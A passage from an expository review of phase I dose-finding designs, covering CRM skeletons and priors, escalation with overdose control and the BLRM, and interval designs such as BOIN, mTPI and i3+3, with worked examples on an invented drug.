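The example fails this test, since data from level 1 alone would send the trial to level 3. *A Simple Technique to Evaluate Model Sensitivity in the Continual Reassessment Method* (Cheung and Chappell, 2002) proposed a looser condition, which *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions* (Chen and Mozgunov, 2024) set out formally. Data from the MTD must keep the trial there, data from any lower dose must move it up, and data from any higher dose must move it down.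 A trial that meets this condition, as the example does, can get stuck only at the MTD.

Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, cite a study of randomly generated dose-toxicity curves in which most of the curves did not meet the conditions for settling on the MTD. Chen and Mozgunov found that failing to meet the conditions can matter in trials of realistic size. They simulated 60-patient trials of two drugs, where investigators don't know how all the combinations rank by toxicity and must list some possible rankings. When the right combination was in the middle of the grid, trials using the usual six rankings found it 15 percent of the time, while trials using six rankings chosen with the conditions in mind found it 26 percent of the time.

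### Choosing a skeleton

A weaker guarantee is easier to get. Cheung (2015), in *A Review of Dose Finding Methods and Theory*, defines an indifference interval as a range around the target, θ ± δ, in which the true risk of the chosen dose will eventually stay. This assumes that at least one dose has a risk in that range. In 2009 Lee and Cheung turned the idea into a recipe for skeletons. At the value of a where the model is about to switch between two neighbouring doses, the recipe puts the lower dose's risk at θ − δ and the higher one's at θ + δ. Taking logarithms gives

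log s_i / log s_(i−1) = log(θ + δ) / log(θ − δ)

For the invented drug, θ is 0.30. If δ is 0.05, the ratio is 0.757, and placing 0.30 at 50 mg gives a skeleton of 0.06, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. In the long run, a trial with this skeleton would choose a dose with a risk between 25 and 35 percent. The original skeleton guarantees only a wider range, 22 to 38 percent, because its top values are further apart.

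A very small δ works badly in a small trial, although it looks better in theory. With δ at 0.01, the skeleton runs only from 0.24 to 0.34, so one patient's result could move the recommendation by several levels. *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* gives a similar example, a skeleton of 0.12, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.36, which would make it hard to tell the middle three doses apart.

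The prior for *a* needs calibrating too, and a vague prior isn't necessarily neutral. The running example's prior, with a variance of 1.34, gives the lowest dose a 25 percent chance of being the MTD and the highest a 29 percent chance, leaving 9 to 14 percent for each dose in between. Raising the variance to 4 puts 72 percent of the probability on those two doses. The statistical plan for *TRAFIC*, a rheumatoid arthritis trial with five doses, instead sets the variance so that each dose is about equally likely to be the MTD. Oron and Hoff simulated 32-patient trials with one skeleton and three different priors. When the top dose was the MTD, the trials found it 29, 41 or 7 percent of the time, depending on the prior.

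Yin and Yuan (2009), in *Bayesian Model Averaging Continual Reassessment Method in Phase I Clinical Trials*, use several skeletons instead of relying on one. Their design averages the estimates from all the skeletons, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. They tested four skeletons in simulated trials with eight doses, up to 30 patients and a target toxicity risk of 30 percent. When the top dose was the MTD, single skeletons selected it in between 47 and 91 percent of trials, and averaging selected it in 75 percent. The skeleton that scored 91 percent did so partly because it favoured the top dose. In another scenario, where the top dose had a 50 percent toxicity risk, the same skeleton recommended that dose in 57 percent of trials.

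Averaging therefore protects against a bad skeleton, but it usually does slightly worse than the best one. It is also slow to adapt. In three of the four scenarios Yin and Yuan examined, the weights began to separate only after 12 to 24 patients. They recommend three to five skeletons but add that most single skeletons do reasonably well. *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed data from a real trial with six ways of choosing a skeleton, and all six gave the same MTD.

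### Why not add a second parameter?

A second parameter would let the data change the curve's steepness as well as its height, but most patients end up at a single dose, and results from one dose can't determine both. Suppose the CRM settles at 50 mg and the data establish that the risk there is 30 percent. If the odds of a DLT are proportional to the dose raised to the power b, the risk at 70 mg would be 38 percent when b is 1 and 62 percent when b is 4. Both curves fit the results at 50 mg equally well. O'Quigley and Conaway warn that a two-parameter fit can therefore become unstable, or depend on the prior for its shape and behave erratically as the prior's influence fades.

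A second parameter can help during escalation, once patients have been treated at several doses. Oron and Hoff describe a trial by Neuenschwander and colleagues with 15 doses and a one-parameter model. None of the first 16 patients had a DLT, so the investigators skipped from level 4 to level 7, where both of the next two patients had one. The model still recommended level 9. The investigators stopped the trial and switched to a two-parameter model with a heavier penalty for toxicity, which recommended level 6. Two of the nine patients treated there had DLTs, and level 6 became the MTD. Given the same results, the original model would have chosen level 8. The new penalty may account for some of the improvement, so the case doesn't show that two parameters are generally better.

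### Settling on a dose too early

Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) proved in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies* that no design, however good its fitted curve, can be sure of settling on the MTD for every rising dose-toxicity curve. Suppose a trial settles at 33 mg, where the risk is 20 percent. That is the wrong dose if the risk at 50 mg is 30 percent, but the right one if it is 65 percent. Results at 33 mg look the same in both cases, so the trial would have to keep treating some patients at 50 mg to tell them apart.

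Azriel and colleagues propose alternating between the two doses whose estimated risks lie on either side of the target, or choosing between them at random and increasingly favouring the better one. These designs find the MTD in the long run, but they give some patients a dose that looks second best. Azriel and colleagues cite Shu and O'Quigley, who consider it unacceptable to give any dose other than the current best estimate. The theorem also concerns trials of unlimited length. With 50 patients or fewer, the designs that Azriel and colleagues simulated mostly found the MTD less than half the time. Cheung gives up the guarantee of finding the exact MTD and calibrates the CRM to an indifference interval, which seems sensible for a trial of 30 people.

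Oron and Hoff raise an objection that does apply to small trials. After a few cohorts, each new result changes the estimates so little that the recommended dose often stops changing, even though the data are still sparse. They simulated trials with 16 cohorts of two patients and counted a trial as settled after five identical doses in a row. About half had settled by the eighth cohort and 80 to 90 percent by the twelfth, but those that settled early were no more likely to be at the right dose. In one scenario, the simulated trials started at the maximum tolerated dose, and a fifth of them moved off it immediately and never returned.

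Most of this variation came from the order in which patients arrived. Oron and Hoff gave every simulated trial the same 32 patients, each with a fixed tolerance for the drug, and shuffled only their order. The number of cohorts treated at the MTD varied about as much as it had when the patients differed between trials. A few unusually sensitive patients can hold a trial at low doses if they arrive at the start, but would hardly affect it if they arrived later.

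They also compared the CRM with an up-and-down design, which raises the dose after two patients in a row without a DLT and lowers it after every DLT. In 25-patient trials with seven doses and randomly generated curves, the two designs found the MTD about equally often.

| Result | CRM | Up-and-down |
|---|---|---|
| Found the MTD | 53% | 51% |
| Treated at least half the patients at the MTD | 43% | 12% |
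| Treated fewer at the MTD than an equal split across doses would | 29% | 14% |

The CRM performs better on average, but it is more of a gamble for the patients in any one trial. Investigators run only one trial, and they can't tell from a steady recommendation whether that trial has gone well.

### A jump that the data cannot reveal

Suppose none of the first nine patients on the invented drug had a DLT. With the original skeleton and prior, 50 mg looks very safe: its mean estimated risk is 10 percent, and the chance that its true risk exceeds 30 percent is about 7 percent. The dose with an estimated risk closest to the target is 93 mg, at 29 percent, but the ban on skipping doses limits the next cohort to 50 mg.

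Now suppose the true risks at the first three doses are unchanged but the risk at 50 mg is 65 percent, perhaps because the drug overwhelms the liver's ability to clear it somewhere above 33 mg. Nobody has taken 50 mg, so nine patients without a DLT are exactly as likely as before, and that result gives no evidence of the higher risk.

The model's confidence comes from its family of curves. For the modelled risk at 50 mg to be 65 percent, the parameter a would have to be 0.36, which would put the risks at the three lower doses at 34, 44 and 56 percent. The chance of all nine patients avoiding a DLT would then be only 0.4 percent, so the calculation almost rules out that value of a. No curve in the family is low at 33 mg and very high at 50 mg, so the model gives that pattern no probability.

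Of the next three patients, about two on average will have a DLT. The table shows how the model responds to each result.

| DLTs in three patients at 50 mg | Chance if the true risk is 65% | New estimate at 50 mg | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 6% | 70 mg |
| 1 | 24% | 19% | 70 mg |
| 2 | 44% | 28% | 50 mg |
| 3 | 27% | 37% | 33 mg |

The trial returns to a lower dose only if all three patients at 50 mg have a DLT. After two DLTs, it would give the same dose to three more people, whereas the 3+3 rule would reject the dose at once. The trial is slower to lower the dose because the curve is also fitted to the nine good results that led to 50 mg. After two DLTs, the curve gives only a 43 percent chance that the risk at 50 mg exceeds 30 percent. That chance would be 92 percent based on the three results at 50 mg alone, if every risk from 0 to 100 percent were considered equally likely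 beforehand.

A prostate cancer trial that Mathew and colleagues published in 2004 went wrong in a similar way. As Oron and Hoff recount, the trial had a target DLT rate of 30 percent and started at the third of six doses, where none of the first six patients had a DLT. Based on the model, it then jumped to the sixth dose, which no one had taken, and three of four patients had DLTs. It dropped to the fourth dose, where five of six patients had DLTs, and then returned to the third, where three of six more did. In total, half of the 22 patients had a DLT. The investigators recommended the third dose, although the model's final estimate pointed to the second, which the trial had never used.

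### Tried and untried doses

Estimating the risk at a dose between two that patients have taken is interpolation. If risk rises with dose, and is 20 percent at 33 mg and 45 percent at 70 mg, the risk at 50 mg must lie between those figures, whatever the shape of the curve. Estimating the risk above the highest tried dose is extrapolation. The same assumption then guarantees only that the risk is at least as high as at the highest tried dose, and any upper limit has to come from the model or from other evidence.

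Calibrated skeletons, averaging and alternating between two doses mostly improve interpolation. Averaging can help with a jump, but only if the investigators anticipated it. Suppose they gave equal weight to a second skeleton with the same values at the first three doses and 0.65 at 50 mg. Nine patients without a DLT at the first three doses would leave the weights equal, because the skeletons are identical there. The averaged estimate at 50 mg would be 22 percent instead of 10, and the trial would still escalate to that dose. If two of three patients then had DLTs at 50 mg, the second skeleton's weight would rise to 83 percent and the averaged estimate to 45 percent. A trial with the cautious rule, which never picks a dose whose estimate exceeds the target, would return to 33 mg, whereas with the first skeleton alone it would stay at 50 mg.

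Jaki and colleagues prefer methods with no fixed curve when little is known about a drug. These methods can fit a sudden jump in toxicity once patients have taken the dose where it occurs, but before that their estimate depends on the investigators' prior opinion.

For an untried dose, the ban on skipping levels helps more, because it keeps the trial from passing several untested doses at once. Smaller steps help if the risk rises steeply but smoothly. If it jumps at 40 mg, adding a 42 mg dose would only change which cohort is harmed. Blood levels, animal studies and moderate side effects may give warning where DLT counts can't, though not for every drug.

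Investigators can also limit how many people take a new dose before anyone knows its effects. If three patients take 50 mg together at a true risk of 65 percent, the expected number of DLTs is 1.95. If they take it one at a time and the team stops after the first DLT, the expected number falls to 0.96, but the process can take up to eight weeks longer. Even at a dose exactly on target, the first three patients would usually include at least one DLT, so a first DLT at a new dose is a good reason to pause and review the case but not enough to reject the dose.

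## Capping the chance of an overdose

The continual reassessment method (CRM) picks the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target, so an estimate 10 percentage points above the target counts the same as one 10 points below. *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule* gives an example with a target of 30 percent. Two of ten patients had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) at the lower dose, and four of another ten had one at the higher dose. The estimated risks are therefore 20 and 40 percent, and the CRM rates the two doses equally. But under the example's probability distributions, the chance that the true risk exceeds 30 percent is about 20 percent at the lower dose and 73 percent at the higher one.

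Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) caps the chance of an overdose. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) presented it in *Cancer phase I clinical trials* as a direct answer to the ethical need to control the probability of overdosing.

### How the rule works

The original version fits a curve with two unknowns, the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and the DLT probability at the starting dose. Doctors can form an opinion about both, which makes it easier to choose a prior. After each patient, a program uses the results so far to compute the posterior distribution of the MTD. The next patient gets the highest dose whose probability of being above the MTD is at most α, the feasibility bound, which is usually 0.25.

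Babb and colleagues' example was a trial of the cancer drug fluorouracil, with doses from 140 to 425 mg per square metre and a target DLT rate of one in three. Before the trial, the model gave every dose in the range an equal chance of being the MTD. If the first patient has no DLT at 140 mg, the second gets 211 mg, a quarter of the way up the range. *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* (Wheeler, 2016) shows one simulated trial of this kind with a true MTD of 300 mg. The first five doses were 140, 211, 243, 261 and 276 mg. The first DLT came with the eleventh patient, and by then the dose had reached 336 mg. The cap limits the chance of an overdose as estimated from the data so far, so some patients can still get doses above the true MTD.

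### What α implies about the cost of errors

A choice of α is also a choice about how much worse it is to overshoot than to undershoot. Suppose each milligram above the MTD costs R times as much as each milligram below it. One more milligram does harm if the dose is already above the MTD, which has probability H(x), and does good if it is still below, which has probability 1 − H(x). The expected cost of the extra milligram is

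R × H(x) − [1 − H(x)]

Going up is worthwhile as long as this is negative. The best dose is the one where it reaches zero:

H(x) = 1/(1 + R), so α = 1/(1 + R)

An α of 0.25 therefore means that R is 3, an α of 0.10 means that R is 9, and an α of 0.50 treats the two errors as equally bad. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* suggests using this ratio to choose α, since doctors may find it easier to say how much worse an overdose is than to pick a percentile. It also cites a proof that, among dosing methods that respect the cap, EWOC minimizes how far below the MTD patients are dosed on average.

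The formula assumes that the harm from a dosing error is proportional to its size, so 20 mg too much is exactly twice as bad as 10 mg too much. That is doubtful for a drug with a steep dose-toxicity curve, because the second 10 mg may do far more harm than the first.

### The same nine patients

The cap works with any model that gives a posterior distribution, so we can keep the CRM's curve and prior for the invented drug and see what the cap alone changes.

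| Dose (mg) | Estimated DLT risk | Chance that the risk exceeds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 5% |
| 33 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 43% |
| 70 | 0.42 | 78% |
| 93 | 0.57 | 96% |

The CRM gives the next three patients 50 mg, because 0.28 is closest to the target. With α at 0.25, EWOC keeps them at 33 mg. The investigators could justify 50 mg only if they considered an overshoot at most 1.3 times as bad as an undershoot. If they considered it more than four times as bad, they would have to go down to 20 mg. A vaguer prior, with a variance of 4 instead of 1.34, hardly changes the figures.

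The single DLT at 33 mg accounts for most of the difference. After the first six patients, none of whom had a DLT, the chance that 50 mg was too toxic was only 17 percent, so EWOC would have selected 50 mg next if there were no ban on skipping doses.

The cap also depends on the curve being right. In the earlier example where the risk jumps to 65 percent at 50 mg, the model's estimated chance that this dose was above the target was only 7 percent, so EWOC would have allowed it, just as the CRM did. But two DLTs in the first three patients at 50 mg raised that estimate to 43 percent, so EWOC would then have returned to 33 mg, while the CRM stayed at 50 mg.

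Differences between patients can also make the cap fail. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control* describes simulations with two groups of patients who tolerate different doses. More patients received overdoses when the design ignored this difference. Including an irrelevant patient characteristic in the design did little harm.

### The version used in industry

Drug companies mostly use a related design, the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM). Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer introduced it in *Critical aspects of the Bayesian approach to phase I cancer trials* (2008). They compared it with the CRM, using data from a real trial and simulations, and found that the two methods performed similarly overall. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* calls the BLRM the predominant model in the recent literature.

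The model gives the odds of a DLT at dose d as

odds = c × (d/d*)^b

where d* is a reference dose, c is the odds of a DLT there and b is the steepness of the curve. In *Phase I dose-escalation oncology trials with sequential multiple schedules*, the reference dose is the expected MTD, and the prior for c has a mean of 1/2, which corresponds to a risk of one in three.

The investigators also divide the possible risks into three ranges: underdosing, the target range and overdosing. With a target of 25 percent, the target range might run from 16 to 33 percent. After each cohort, the program calculates how likely each dose's risk is to fall in each range. The next cohort can receive a dose only if the probability that it is an overdose is below a limit, again usually 25 percent. The ceritinib trial in *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* counted a risk above 33 percent as overdosing,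 while *A Phase Ib, open-label, dose-finding study of alpelisib in combination with paclitaxel* set the threshold at 35 percent. A recent Pfizer trial, *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437*, used the same 25 percent limit but also considered blood levels and laboratory results.

This makes the cap looser than in the original EWOC, where any risk above the target counts as an overdose. Suppose the threshold for the invented drug is 35 percent, with the same one-parameter curve as before. The chance of overdosing at 50 mg is then 31 percent instead of 43. That is still too high, so the next three patients get 33 mg under either rule. What happens after that depends on the threshold:

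| DLTs in three more patients at 33 mg | Chance on the true curve | Next dose, 30% threshold | Next dose, 35% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 33 mg | 50 mg |
| 1 | 38% | 20 mg | 33 mg |
| 2 | 10% | 20 mg | 20 mg |
| 3 | 1% | 10 mg | 20 mg |

With the 30 percent threshold, the trial cannot move to a higher dose after the next cohort, whatever the results. Even if all three patients avoid a DLT, the chance that 50 mg is too toxic is 26 percent, one point over the cap. At least 15 patients would receive lower doses before anyone received the true MTD, compared with nine under the CRM. If one of the three has a DLT, the trial drops to 20 mg, where the true risk is only 10 percent.

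The dose misses by one point partly because there are only six doses to choose from. EWOC's inventors had continuous doses in mind, so a trial with fixed dose levels needs a rounding rule. According to *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017), investigators can round down for safety or round to the nearest dose to explore more of the range. They can also write a small tolerance into the protocol, and a tolerance of two percentage points would allow 50 mg here.

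### Raising α during the trial

A low α makes most sense at the start, when the investigators know least and an overdose could be large. Many trials therefore begin at about 0.25 and raise α towards 0.50 as results come in. At 0.50, each patient gets the median estimate of the MTD. A trial of the cancer drug R115777, with doses from 60 to 600 mg per square metre, raised α from 0.30 to 0.50. After 33 patients, the median estimate was 328 mg, though the 95 percent interval still ran from about 160 to 536 mg.

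Raising α also solves a problem at the end of the trial. If α stays at 0.25, the last patients are still getting a deliberately low dose, and the investigators must decide whether to recommend the next dose or the median estimate. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, found that the next dose tended to be too low and the median estimate too high. They also mention Berry and colleagues' concern that the median may be much larger than any dose given during the trial. When α reaches 0.50, the next dose and the median estimate are the same.

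The simplest schedules raise α by a fixed amount after every patient, whatever the outcome, so the dose can increase straight after a DLT. With a fixed α, EWOC never does this, because a DLT shifts the whole distribution of the MTD downwards. But that shift gets smaller as data accumulate, and raising α pushes the dose up. Wheeler proved that a large enough rise in α will increase the dose even after a DLT, except when the results have already ruled out every higher dose. In the simulated fluorouracil trial, α would have had to rise from 0.25 to 0.34 to increase the dose after a DLT in the eleventh patient. By the twenty-fourth patient, a rise to 0.30 was enough, and real trials have used steps of 0.05.

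The invented trial could have the same problem. A schedule by Chu, Lin and Shih raises α to 0.50 halfway through the trial. If the trial were planned for 18 patients, α would be 0.50 when the tenth was dosed. The 43 percent chance that 50 mg is too toxic would then be acceptable, so the trial would escalate to 50 mg immediately after a cohort with a DLT.

The remedy is to raise α only when patients avoid DLTs. Wheeler and colleagues proposed this formula, with a maximum of 0.50:

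α = α_min + (0.50 − α_min) × m/S

α_min is the starting value, m is the number of patients after the first who have had no DLT, and S determines how quickly α rises. For a 40-patient trial with a target DLT rate of one in three, they set S at 12.7, so that α reaches 0.50 about halfway through if DLTs occur at the target rate. If α starts at 0.25, each patient without a DLT raises it by about 0.02, and a patient with a DLT leaves it unchanged.

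In their simulations, this schedule found the MTD about as well as schedules that could raise the dose after a DLT, so there is little reason to use one that allows such increases. The increases were small when any dose was possible, averaging 3.5 mg per square metre. With six fixed doses they were extremely rare, but each was a full step of 50 mg.

### Is the cap too cautious?

Zhou, Yuan and Nie (2018), in *Accuracy, safety, and reliability of novel Phase I trial designs*, compared six designs by simulation and concluded that EWOC and the BLRM were "excessively conservative". Both were safe but worse than the CRM at finding the MTD. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* also found that the BLRM seldom picked the right dose, especially when the lowest dose was the MTD, and suggests that the 25 percent cap may have been stopping escalation too early.

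Wheeler and colleagues' results for a fixed α were similar. EWOC with a fixed α caused slightly fewer DLTs than the versions with a rising α, but it treated the smallest share of patients at the MTD in eight of ten scenarios with fixed doses. It did best in the other two, where the lowest dose was the MTD. That seems to contradict the hybrid-design study, though different stopping rules may explain this. A trial that closes when even the lowest dose exceeds the cap on overdose risk can't recommend that dose, whereas Wheeler and colleagues' simulated trials continued at the lowest dose.

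Some comparisons were more favorable to the cap. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues listed EWOC among the designs that performed well at a target of 20 percent. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* found it more accurate than accelerated titration, although accelerated titration is easier to beat than the CRM. Yuan also helped to invent BOIN, one of the designs that did well in the 2018 comparison. In the US Food and Drug Administration's review of BOIN, *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, Gao, Fernandes and Klein cautioned that such results depend on the chosen scenarios and measures of performance.

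A score for finding the MTD penalizes a dose one level too low as much as a dose one level too high. Investigators who set α at 0.25 are treating an overshoot as three times as bad as an undershoot, so by that standard the design deserves some credit for missing on the low side. But that argument applies mainly to patients in the trial. If the recommended dose is also too low, later patients may benefit less, and the investigators may not have considered them when choosing α.

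Frankel, Garrett‐Mayer and Krailo (2022), in *Explicit underdose control based on toxicity*, defended the BLRM against a proposal to add a second rule to guard against doses that are too low. In the proposal's example, none of three patients had a DLT at 10, 25, 50 or 100 mg, yet the cap ruled out 200 mg. Frankel and colleagues replied that investigators rarely double the dose so late in a trial, and asked whether the model would have allowed 140 mg. On this view, the list of doses may be at fault. That is a fair answer to the example, but the invented drug's step from 33 to 50 mg is ordinary, and the strict cap blocks it even after five of six patients at 33 mg have avoided a DLT.

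They also pointed out that the BLRM caps the dose and leaves doctors to choose within that limit. Doctors can therefore choose a lower dose if the cap is too high, but they can't go above it if it is too low.

Frankel and colleagues' best argument is that the MTD may not be worth finding so exactly. They wrote that no clinical data support any particular target rate, and that many newer drugs are effective at doses well below the highest tolerable one. Neuenschwander had told them that he now preferred to specify an acceptable range of rates, such as 0 to 15 percent, depending on the clinical setting. Patients who will take a drug for years may benefit from a design that tends to stop a level early. Frankel and colleagues accept that underdosing remains a serious concern for short treatments meant to cure, and a fixed α of 0.25 is hard to defend for those treatments.

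## Escalating by a precomputed table

The continual reassessment method (CRM) and escalation with overdose control (EWOC) need a new calculation after every cohort. Model-assisted designs replace that calculation with a table that gives a decision for every possible count of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). The best known of these designs is the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which Liu and Yuan (2013) proposed in *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials*.

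### Two boundaries

BOIN calculates the share of patients who have had a DLT at the current dose, counting every cohort that has received that dose, and compares it with two fixed boundaries. If the share is at or below the lower boundary, the next cohort gets the next dose up. If it is above the upper boundary, the next cohort gets the next dose down. Otherwise, the dose stays the same.

A few older designs also worked this way, but Liu and Yuan found a better way to choose the boundaries. Besides the target φ, the investigators name two DLT rates, φ1, the highest at which they would still want to raise the dose, and φ2, the lowest at which they would want to reduce it. The defaults are 0.6 and 1.4 times the target, so a target of 0.30 gives 0.18 and 0.42. Liu and Yuan then assume the true rate at the current dose is equally likely to be φ1, φ or φ2, and choose the boundaries that make a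 wrong decision least likely.

The best decision is the one that suits whichever of the three rates makes the results most probable. Suppose m of n patients have had a DLT. The lower boundary is the point where φ1 and φ explain the results equally well:

φ1^m × (1 − φ1)^(n − m) = φ^m × (1 − φ)^(n − m)

Taking logarithms and solving for m/n gives the lower boundary, λe. The same steps with φ and φ2 give the upper one, λd:

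λe = ln[(1 − φ1)/(1 − φ)] / ln[φ(1 − φ1)/(φ1(1 − φ))]

λd = ln[(1 − φ)/(1 − φ2)] / ln[φ2(1 − φ)/(φ(1 − φ2))]

For a target of 0.30, the boundaries are about 0.236 and 0.359. The formulas don't depend on the number of patients, so the same boundaries apply at every dose and for every cohort size.

"Optimal" means only that no other boundaries have a lower error rate under these assumptions. Averaged over the three rates, the decision is still wrong 54 percent of the time with three patients at a dose and 46 percent with nine, compared with 67 percent for a decision picked at random. Some of these errors are mild, such as moving one level away from a dose that was exactly on target.

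*Should the choice of BOIN design parameter p.tox only depend on the* (2024) questions the default for φ2, which BOIN's software calls p.tox, because there is no clear reason for it to depend only on the target. The exact value may not matter in a small trial. Liu and Yuan consider anything from 1.3 to 1.5 times the target reasonable, and for a target of 0.30, every value in that range gives the same decisions with three, six or nine patients. The 2024 paper also finds BOIN settings that reproduce the 3+3 rule with a target of either 17.6 or 29 percent, which fits Hather and Mackey's finding that the 3+3 rule has no single target.

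### The table for a 30 percent target

| Patients at the dose | Go up | Stay | Go down | Also eliminate the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 DLTs | 1 | 2 or more | 3 |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more | 4 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 or more | 5 or more |

The last column comes from a separate safety rule. Once at least three patients have taken a dose, the trial permanently drops that dose and all higher ones if there is more than a 95 percent chance that the dose's DLT risk exceeds the target. If that happens at the lowest dose, the trial ends. Two DLTs in three patients give a 92 percent chance, just short of the threshold. For this rule, the statistician assumes beforehand that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Gao and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the derivation of the boundaries, which allows only three possible rates.

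In the common data set, one of three patients at 33 mg had a DLT. That rate, 33 percent, lies between the boundaries, so the next three patients also get 33 mg. The result barely distinguishes a true DLT rate of 30 percent from one of 42 percent, because its probability is 0.44 in the first case and 0.42 in the second.

The 3+3 rule makes the same choice, but if one of the new patients has a DLT, it rejects 33 mg, while BOIN treats another three patients at that dose. BOIN therefore has a 71 percent chance of going up to 50 mg after one or two more cohorts at 33 mg, compared with 51 percent for the 3+3 rule. If two of the new patients have DLTs, BOIN goes down to 20 mg but can return to 33 mg later.

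BOIN also works with cohorts of any size. *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design* (Yuan, Hess and colleagues, 2016) lists decisions for every number of patients from 1 to 18. The 3+3 rule has no instruction for a trial that can evaluate only five of six patients. Under BOIN, if one of those five has had a DLT, the rate is 20 percent and the dose goes up.

They illustrate this with an invented trial in which two of the first three patients at the fourth dose have DLTs. A 3+3 trial would stop and recommend the third dose. The BOIN trial goes back to the third dose, gets good results and returns to the fourth. By the end, five of the 17 patients at the fourth dose (29 percent) have had DLTs, and the trial recommends that dose. The example shows how the design can recover from an unlucky cohort, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

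### Other ways to fill in the table

The modified toxicity probability interval design (mTPI) is a little older than BOIN. *An Integrated Dose-Finding Tool for Phase I Trials in Oncology* (Yang, Wang and Ji, 2015) describes how it works. Investigators first choose a range of acceptable DLT rates around the target, such as 25 to 35 percent. From the results at the current dose, a program calculates the probability that the true rate is below, inside or above that range. It then divides each probability by the width of the interval it covers. The dose goes up, stays the same or goes down depending on which of the three results is largest.

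The division by width causes a serious flaw. Suppose three of six patients have had a DLT:

| True DLT rate | Probability | Width | Probability ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 7% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 25–35% | 13% | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| Above 35% | 80% | 0.65 | 1.23 |

The design keeps treating patients at this dose, even though the dose has an 80 percent chance of being too toxic. *A Unified Decision Framework for Phase I Dose-Finding Designs* (Duan, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The calculation gives a narrow range an advantage over a wide one because a narrow range counts as a simpler explanation.

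A later version, mTPI-2, removes the advantage by cutting the wide ranges into pieces of the same width as the acceptable one, such as 35 to 45 percent and 45 to 55 percent. The dose is then chosen according to the piece with the highest probability. With three DLTs in six patients, that piece is 45 to 55 percent, with a probability of 22 percent, so the dose goes down. The keyboard design works the same way, except that the pieces are called keys, and Duan and colleagues treat the two designs as equivalent.

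*The i3+3 Design for Phase I Clinical Trials* (Liu, Wang and Ji, 2019) offers a rule that needs only simple arithmetic. The dose goes up if the observed DLT rate is below the acceptable range and stays the same if the rate is inside it. If the rate is above the range, the doctors recalculate it with one DLT fewer. They keep the same dose if the new rate is below the range and lower the dose otherwise. They take this extra step because a single DLT changes the rate a great deal when there are few patients. With three DLTs in six patients, one fewer would give 33 percent, which is not below the range, so the dose goes down.

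All of these designs would keep the invented trial at 33 mg. With a target of 30 percent and an acceptable range of 25 to 35 percent, BOIN, mTPI-2, the keyboard design and i3+3 make the same decision to go up, stay or go down for every possible result in three, six or nine patients. Only mTPI differs, because it stays at the same dose after three DLTs in six patients and after two or four in nine. Designs that agree at this target can disagree at others. With a target of 17 percent and an acceptable range of 12 to 22 percent, mTPI-2 goes down after one DLT in three patients, while i3+3 stays. But for many trials, the choice among the newer tables matters much less than one would expect from the number of papers about them.

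### Why publish every decision in advance?

A table lets doctors, ethics committees and regulators check every decision before the first patient is treated. Liu, Wang and Ji report that review boards and regulators objected to mTPI's rule to stay at the same dose after three DLTs in six patients. The reviewers didn't need to understand the calculation to see that a 50 percent DLT rate was too high for a 30 percent target. A similar flaw in a CRM trial could go unnoticed until a particular run of results exposed it, unless the team had worked through the possible pathways beforehand.

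Investigators can also change an entry they dislike. Yang and colleagues' software lets them do this, then simulates trials to show how the change affects safety and accuracy. It also searches for mTPI settings that would produce the edited table. This check is useful because several changes that each look sensible may together produce a table that no longer matches the stated target.

Nobody has to run a program during the trial, so a software error or an absent statistician can't delay a dosing decision. An auditor can later compare each dose with the table. The 3+3 rule has the same advantages, but Cui points out that BOIN's boundaries also follow from a declared target, and argues that such a table can be more honest than a black box.

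### What the table leaves out

BOIN's next move depends only on the results at the current dose. The six patients who took 10 and 20 mg without a DLT do not affect it, although they are the reason the CRM would go up to 50 mg. The size of the next step does not affect it either. Liu and Yuan acknowledge that designs of this kind do not look ahead, and that a trial can alternate between two doses if one is far too low and the other far too high.

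In the earlier example where the DLT risk jumps from 20 percent at 33 mg to 65 percent at 50 mg, BOIN, like the CRM, goes up to 50 mg after nine patients without a DLT. If two of the first three patients at 50 mg have DLTs, BOIN returns to 33 mg at once, whereas the CRM stays at 50 mg. But the chance that at most one of the next three patients at 33 mg has a DLT is 90 percent. In that case, no more than one of the six patients at 33 mg has had a DLT, so three more patients are treated at 50 mg, and about two of them will have a DLT. The elimination rule stops further use of 50 mg once four of the six patients at that dose have had one.

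In this example, BOIN can also raise the dose right after a cohort whose DLT rate was above the target, for instance if one of the three new patients at 33 mg has a DLT. Cheung's coherence principle would forbid this. Liu and Yuan reply that data from all the patients at a dose are better evidence than data from the last three. BOIN never raises the dose when the overall DLT rate at the current dose is above the target.

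Ignoring the other doses seems to weaken a design less than one might expect. Duan and colleagues concede that treating the risks at different doses as unrelated is plainly wrong, but argue that practical limits, such as moving only one level at a time, make up for it. Liu and Yuan found that assuming in advance that higher doses were more likely to be too toxic didn't improve the design. In most simulations, BOIN finds the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) about as often as the CRM does.

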